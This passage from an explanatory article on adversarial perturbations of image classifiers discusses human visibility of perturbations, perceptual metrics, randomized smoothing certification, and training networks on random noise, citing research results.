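If the threshold is 4 levels and r* is 0.2, a semi-random perturbation becomes hard to see at m = (51/4)², or about 160, which is about 0.1% of the dimensions of a 224 × 224 colour picture. At m = 1,505 the perturbation is a third of the threshold, so Fawzi and colleagues' suggestion is plausible for such pictures. At m = 10 it is four times the threshold, and most people should see it on a picture without much texture.

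For a classifier with r* = 1, the perturbation at m = 1,505 is 6.6 levels in size and would probably be visible. Training a network to resist attacks tends to increase r*, which can make successful attacks easier to see. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool such robust networks reliably.

### Why changes of equal length can look different

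The 4-level threshold applies to fine, grainy noise. Other patterns of the same length can be much easier or harder to see, because the eye blurs very fine detail. If a picture is so far away that the eye averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, independent noise of 1.3 levels shrinks to about 0.3 levels. A smooth pattern of the same length that barely changes within each block stays at 1.3 levels, which makes it four times as strong as the blurred noise.

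The eye is insensitive to both very fine and very gradual changes, so patterns between these extremes are the most visible. Low-frequency attacks can therefore be easier to see than white noise of the same length, even though they need shorter perturbations than attacks restricted to a random subspace of the same dimension.

The picture itself can also hide a perturbation. *Learning to Observe* (2019) notes that people notice noise much more easily on a plain background than on a textured one. This effect, called masking, is strongest when the background has detail of about the same fineness as the pattern. *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses* gives measurements for a pattern of fine stripes:

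| Background | Contrast at which people detect the stripes |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8% |
| Noise with detail of every fineness | 10.3% |
| Noise without detail close to the stripes' own fineness | 1.3% |

The full noise raised the threshold thirteenfold, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the components similar to the stripes. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* reports similar masking patterns for edges in photographs. By the same mechanism, grass or gravel should hide fine-grained noise that would be obvious in a clear sky.

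Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, directly tested the weakness of length as a measure of visibility. For each of six photographs, they used several models of vision to compute the distortions of a given length that should be easiest and hardest to see. They then adjusted the strength of each distortion until observers could pick out the distorted photograph 75% of the time. White noise was the baseline, because a model that measures only length predicts that all distortions of the same length are equally visible.

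They fitted some of the models to people's ratings of image quality. Each of these models produced at least one distortion that was easier or harder to see than the baseline predicted. A model with only 12 adjustable numbers, which imitates early stages of human vision, best predicted how visible the distortions were. It did better than a network with 436,908 adjustable numbers that had matched the ratings slightly more closely. So a model can predict how people react to familiar kinds of damage and still fail to predict how visible a distortion designed for it will be.

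Several measures are meant to improve on length by comparing how a neural network responds to two pictures. One of them, LPIPS, measures the distance between the numbers that the network computes at each layer for the two pictures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS against about 14,000 human judgements of attacked photographs. People saw the original and the altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the pictures were the same.

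The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated with the share of people who saw a difference (r = 0.94). LPIPS tracked visibility better than Euclidean length did, even with an untrained network. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could be less accurate for a single picture.

LPIPS can itself be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested cases in which a measure agreed with people about which of two pictures was closer to a third, and found that small perturbations reversed the ranking in about 80% of cases for LPIPS and about 30% for Euclidean distance. Although perceptual measures are useful for comparing ordinary noise, an attacker can find changes that people see clearly but that score as small, or the reverse.

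### Perturbations that people see but misjudge

A perturbation can be visible without seeming important, and it can influence people who do not consciously notice it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) studied perturbations of 32 brightness levels, a size they chose to be noticeable. They computed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

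People made more errors with these perturbations than with the same perturbations flipped upside down. The flipped perturbations are equally strong, so the loss of picture quality alone doesn't easily explain the extra errors. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong options, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the option that the perturbation favoured more often than chance. With unlimited time, however, people generally still saw the original object.

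*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used weaker changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and had to say which looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. At 2 levels, they chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to create the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

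So people respond, very weakly, to changes of a size that viewers in the bird survey usually missed. But when Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, the participants made few errors even at 16 levels. Changes of the size relevant to semi-random noise will therefore rarely alter what a person thinks a picture shows, so the main issue is whether the person notices them.

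### When visibility matters

Fawzi and colleagues treat the result for small subspaces as a warning that classifiers remain vulnerable to noise that is almost entirely random. One reply is that someone still has to search the subspace, which natural noise doesn't do, so the conclusion that classifiers tolerate natural noise would stand. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many attackers don't need to hide their changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling example.

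How well each argument holds up depends on where the noise comes from and on who looks at the picture.

Baker and colleagues describe most noise from digital camera sensors as approximately white. If r* is 0.2 and the boundary is flat, such noise causes a 1% error rate at about 22 levels, more than five times the detection threshold. A viewer would see that the picture was poor long before the classifier began to fail often, so the reply to Fawzi and colleagues is correct for sensor noise.

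The margin disappears when r* is small. White noise at the 4-level threshold causes errors in 1% of draws if r* is about 0.037, and in more if r* is smaller. Ford and colleagues found an error 0.024 away from their panda photograph. If the boundary there is flat, noise that people can barely detect would change the label in about 6% of draws. Invisible noise can therefore cause errors without an adversary, although it is still larger than r* by the factor the theory predicts.

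The warning carries more weight when a person inspects the attacker's picture. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* argues that when human operators watch a system, the weakest attacks are the most dangerous because operators can spot stronger ones.

An attacker with full access to the classifier would do better to search the whole space, which yields a much fainter change than searching a small random subspace. The subspace result matters for attackers who can control only a few features of the picture or make only a few queries. If an attacker can see the scores of a two-class affine classifier and r* is 0.2, they could reach the detection threshold with about 161 queries, instead of the 150,529 needed to search every direction. A real attack on a deep network would probably need more queries.

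But an inspector rarely has the original image to compare. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody can detect from pictures that merely don't look suspicious. In one of their examples, a person banned from a building must get past a face recognition camera and human guards. The guards don't know what every banned person looks like, so a disguise works if it resembles a real, mostly uncovered face. In such a setting, noise of 16 levels might pass as the grain of a cheap camera, and the attacker could stop after searching ten directions.

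Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that less visible changes can still make an attack easier to deny or let it continue longer before anyone discovers it. These advantages increase gradually as the change becomes fainter, so no single detection threshold separates safe attacks from dangerous ones.

If nobody inspects the attacker's picture, it doesn't matter whether the noise is visible, and purely random noise can be enough. With r* = 0.2 and one flat boundary, noise of 51 levels changes the label in 16% of draws, so an attacker who submits 14 noisy copies has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. A noise ratio of 388 offers almost no protection, because it compares the noise with r* and doesn't limit how much noise the attacker may add.

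Such an attacker can also use changes that aren't noise. Gilmer and colleagues drew a single line at a random angle across handwritten digits and submitted the images to a network trained to resist small changes. The median number of attempts before an error was six. They point out that knocking over a stop sign is a simpler way to make a self-driving car miss it than computing a subtle pattern for the sign.

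Some attackers in this group must preserve the content of the picture. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image needs the recipient to be able to read it, and someone illegally streaming a boxing match needs viewers to be able to follow it. Gilmer and colleagues note that viewers of a pirated match willingly accept obvious changes. These attackers can add noise until it spoils the content, which usually takes far more noise than people need to notice it.

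The paper's main text argues that a classifier should become easier to attack as it misclassifies a larger volume of the possible inputs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage, arguing that this volume is usually irrelevant to security. He argues that security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. For most undefended networks, for example, the set of pictures produced by the fast gradient sign method has zero volume but contains an error with very high probability. Tests with random noise estimate the share of nearby inputs that a classifier gets wrong. This share is the relevant quantity for sensor noise, but in Goodfellow's view it is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can succeed.

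## Using random noise to test, certify and train classifiers

Random noise is easy to generate, and adding it to a picture requires no knowledge of the classifier. Researchers therefore use it to look for nearby errors, to build classifiers that provably withstand small attacks, and to train networks to be more robust. How well this works depends mainly on how σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, compares with the adversarial distance r*.

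### Testing for nearby errors

Suppose a tester adds noise to a picture 2,000 times and the label never changes. Sutton and colleagues argue that the tester has learned little about the nearest error, because with noise of a fixed length the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Ford and colleagues instead recommend testing with noise, because a measurable error rate suggests that an error lies close to the clean picture.

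The two positions concern different amounts of noise. For a 224 × 224 colour picture with r* = 0.2 and one flat boundary, the number of trials needed is:

| σ | Length of the noise | Chance of an error in one trial | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 39 r* | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 0.04 | 78 r* | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 194 r* | 2.3% | 131 |
| 0.2 | 388 r* | 16% | 18 |

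At σ = 0.02, or about five brightness levels, nobody could run enough trials to expect an error, although the noise is 39 times as long as the smallest successful attack. At σ = 0.1, 131 trials are enough to expect one. Sutton and colleagues used noise at most ten times as long as the attack, which for this picture means a σ of at most 0.005. Ford and colleagues' examples start at σ = 0.04. At a fixed σ, a larger picture with the same r* doesn't require more trials.

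If all 2,000 trials leave the label unchanged, the true error rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. For a flat boundary, the nearest error is then at least 3.0σ away, which is 0.06 for σ = 0.02 and 0.30 for σ = 0.1. Even a million trials would raise this limit only to 4.5σ. Stronger noise is much more informative than more trials, until it destroys the picture's content or reaches places where the boundary curves.

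Ford and colleagues also base their recommendation on the history of failed defences. Many published defences seemed to work only because they left the attacker without useful gradients. An attack that follows the gradient then finds no errors, although they are as close to the input as before. Testing with random noise doesn't use gradients, so hiding them doesn't improve the result.

To show this, they measured the accuracy of ImageNet networks in Gaussian noise with several such defences, including JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, denoising, and random resizing and padding. None of the defences improved accuracy in noise, and other researchers had already shown that none improved resistance to attacks. The developers could have noticed the problem before publishing if they had run this simple test.

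However, a noise test can reject a defence that works, such as the pixel thresholds of the adversarially trained MNIST network. Training on noise can also improve a network's score on the test more than it increases r*. A poor result is therefore a reason to examine a defence more closely, and a defence that scores well still needs to be tested with a strong attack.

### Guarantees from votes over noisy copies

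Randomized smoothing turns tolerance of noise into a guarantee against attacks. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one that the vote shares alone can support. Their procedure has four steps:

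1. Make 100 copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every value, and let a network label them. The most common label is the candidate answer.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit p on the label's true share of the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the guaranteed radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

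No perturbation shorter than R can change the label that wins the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the worst case. Among all networks with a vote share of p at the original picture, a network with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift loses the most votes when an attacker shifts the picture by a length s. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other network keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for any boundary shape.

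The formula for R is the half-space relation between error rate and distance, with 1 − p as the error rate. Ford and colleagues used that relation to estimate r* for a network, an estimate that requires the boundary to be nearly flat. Smoothing doesn't require a flat boundary, but its guarantee applies only to the vote. The network that labels the individual copies may still misclassify a picture very close to the clean one.

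For example, if σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit p is about 0.989 and the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, the noise on each copy has a length of about 194, roughly 170 times the radius.

The radius is so much smaller because only the noise component along the attack direction matters, as in the proof for flat boundaries. A perturbation of length 1.15 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by about three quarters of a brightness level, compared with 128 levels for the noise.

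The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million. Certifying a large radius therefore requires strong noise, in which the network must still recognise the picture.

Randomized smoothing estimates the share of noisy copies that receive each label, and 100,000 copies give the same precision for a picture of any size. Sutton and colleagues, however, count smoothing among the methods that need exponentially many samples in high dimensions, although it doesn't have to find a copy whose label changes. Their objection does apply if the noise is weak. For example, at σ = 0.005, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is 0.019.

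Cohen and colleagues also argue that σ can increase with picture size, because a network can average the noise over more pixels. If copying pixels enlarges a picture from 56 to 224 pixels wide, the network can withstand four times the σ and certify four times the radius.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least that large. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 using σ = 0.25, 37% at radius 1 using σ = 0.5, and 12% at radius 3 using σ = 1. Accuracy without an attack was 67%, 57% and 44%, respectively. Stronger noise thus allowed larger guarantees but led to more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

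Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Classifying a picture without calculating a radius took only 0.15 seconds with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies. The classifier was then 65% accurate, although it declined to answer in 12% of cases. An attacker can make it decline more often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

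Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation needed for certification. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates the predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network with an affine approximation near the picture and calculates how the noise affects that approximation. This makes certification nearly ten times as fast, and the reported certified accuracy is also higher. But these vote shares are only as reliable as the approximation, while counting votes works for any network.

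Other networks can be certified without adding noise because their design limits how quickly the scores can change. With two classes, if the score f changes by at most K per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the label. This bound is the formula for r* in an affine classifier, with K in place of the length of the weight vector.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network of this kind with two billion parameters. It certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network they compared it with, and a version trained for small radii certified 41.2% at radius 0.14. Smoothing had already reached 37% at radius 1 in 2019. However, Hu and colleagues' guarantees are certain and need only one pass through the network, while each picture's guarantee from smoothing has a small chance of being wrong.

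The strongest smoothing results come from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2022 that this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at radius 0.5.

Diffusion-based methods were still ahead in a May 2026 comparison. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) introduces a method that beat every other approach on ImageNet except the diffusion-based ones, and ran 9 to 12 times faster than those. All these guarantees are for very small changes. A perturbation of length 1 changes each value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by less than one brightness level on average.

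### Training on noisy pictures

A smoothed classifier works only if its network recognises noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with the same σ. Noise in training can also improve a network that classifies each picture only once. Ford and colleagues trained the ImageNet network Inception v3 on pictures with Gaussian noise, choosing σ at random between 0 and 0.4 each time. They then tested it on corrupted pictures, averaging accuracy over five levels of severity:

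| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 74.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise, then JPEG compression | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise by 27 points but lowered it by about six points on images with fog or contrast changes. At the strongest contrast setting, accuracy fell from 9.7% to 2.8%. This fits the frequency studies, where networks trained on noise were weaker against smooth, low-frequency disturbances.

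Most of the benefit also disappeared when the noisy pictures were JPEG-compressed, as they are in the published ImageNet-C files. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network labelled 57% of pictures correctly without compression and only 10% with it, though people can hardly see the difference. The network had evidently learned to handle one specific kind of noise. Reports of noise tests should therefore state how the pictures were stored.

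A network can also memorise its training pictures in noise and still do much worse on new ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures. At σ = 0.25 the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. On ImageNet at σ = 0.4, accuracy was 78.3% for training pictures and 65.2% for test pictures. The ImageNet gap is no larger than that of a network trained and tested without noise, so the extra memorisation may be specific to small datasets.

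These error rates limit how much noise training can increase r*. If every CIFAR-10 test picture had an error rate of 22.5% at σ = 0.15, a flat boundary would be only 0.11 from each picture. The rates vary, but errors are spread over many pictures. For a network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%. If the boundary is flat, each of those pictures has an error within a distance of 0.31.

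### Why two studies of noise training disagree

Ford and colleagues found that noise training increased both noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Its effect on noise tolerance was larger than that of adversarial training, and its effect on the distance was smaller. Sutton and colleagues concluded that noise training hardly reduces susceptibility to attacks and makes networks much less accurate. They retrained their small CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of three strengths. Averaged over nine pairs, their results for test pictures were:

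| Standard deviation of the training noise | Accuracy on clean pictures | Correctly classified pictures that the attack could fool | Mean length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.06 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.29 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 0.58 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The two studies measured different things. Sutton and colleagues counted a picture as susceptible if an attack of length 5 or less changed its label. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of length 5 changes each value by an average of 23 brightness levels. By this measure, a network whose r* had risen from 0.3 to 0.9 would look just as susceptible. Sutton and colleagues also didn't test whether their noise-trained networks had become more accurate in noise, which was the largest benefit Ford and colleagues found.

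The attack lengths are more informative but hard to interpret. They fell with weak training noise and rose again with stronger noise. Sutton and colleagues caution that the rise may be a selection effect, because the least accurate networks misclassify many pictures near the boundary, and those pictures drop out of the average. The initial fall may also be misleading, because their one-gradient attack would find shorter perturbations if noise training made the gradient a better guide to the boundary, even if r* stayed the same.

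The loss of accuracy probably has more to do with how they added the noise. In a picture with 3,072 values, uniform noise from a fixed range almost always has about the same total strength. The networks therefore never trained on nearly clean pictures, but they were tested on clean ones. Ford and colleagues varied σ from zero upwards, so their network also trained on pictures with very little noise, and it lost less than two points of accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. ImageNet pictures also have more pixels over which a network can average out the noise.

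Adversarial training remains the stronger method against attacks. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the best network on CIFAR-10 keeps 74% accuracy under attack after adversarial training with 300 million generated pictures. This accuracy was measured against known attacks and is not guaranteed against others. The survey also cites an estimate that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

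### Structured noise and short fine-tuning

In principle, a network could learn more from noise concentrated in the directions an attack uses than from equally strong noise spread over all directions. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues tested this idea inside a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026).

They recorded how an attack or a corruption changed the numbers in the network's second layer. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures. For comparison, they trained other networks with noise of the same total strength spread equally over all directions:

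| Test pictures | No noise | Equal noise in all directions | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack, strength 0.16 | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| Square attack, strength 0.16 | 6% | 59% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise, level 4 | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Motion blur, level 4 | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Structured noise was better in every row except the last. The advantage was largest for motion blur and AutoPGD and smaller for the Square attack, which works without access to the network's internals. Stronger noise reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Adversarial training was still better against attacks. Under the PGD attack at strength 0.1, it gave 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for structured noise.

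The benefit usually depended on knowing the corruption in advance. Noise patterns derived from blur or rotation rarely helped with other corruptions, but patterns derived from one attack helped against others, and a pattern derived from Gaussian noise worked almost as well against AutoPGD. Preble and colleagues found some similar gains with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but they tested that model less thoroughly.

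Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, also found little transfer between corruptions. They fine-tuned a transformer already trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian noise or blur. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on noise also raised accuracy on new noisy pictures. Neither kind of training noticeably changed accuracy on the other corruption or on clean pictures.

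The short fine-tuning may have avoided the losses that Inception v3 suffered with fog and contrast, but Gao and colleagues didn't test either corruption. They also used only 1,000 new pictures, too few to reliably detect a change of one or two points.

### Targets between the average and the worst case

Noise training minimises the average error over random perturbations, while adversarial training minimises the error under the worst one. Two papers propose objectives in between. In *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) raise the loss for each random perturbation to the power q, average the results, and take the q-th root. This gives the average loss when q = 1 and approaches the worst case as q grows. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) ignore the worst fraction ρ of perturbations and minimise the highest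 loss among the rest.

Sutton and colleagues define a related property: a classifier is stable "with confidence υ" if a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged with a probability of at least υ. They warn that this probability can be very close to 1 even when a short attack exists. The flat-boundary theory shows how serious the problem is for noise on all pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour picture and random perturbations of length up to 1, the required adversarial distance is:

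| Share of perturbations that may change the label | Required r* |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 |
| One in a million | 0.012 |
| About 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁰ | 0.5 |
| None | 1 |

Even a tolerance of one in a million is only slightly stricter than the average case. Rice and colleagues' target has the same problem. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and r* is 0.5, q would have to be about 9,400 for their measure to reach even 0.1. So for pixel noise, no practical choice of ρ or q gives much protection against a deliberate attack. Such targets still suit sensor noise, where the probability of an error is what matters.

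An intermediate target is more demanding when the perturbation has only a few dimensions. Rotation, for example, has only one, the angle. If a picture can turn by up to 30 degrees either way and ρ is 1%, the classifier may fail on only 0.6 of the 60 degrees. This is close to a worst-case requirement, and a few hundred random rotations would probably reveal a violation.
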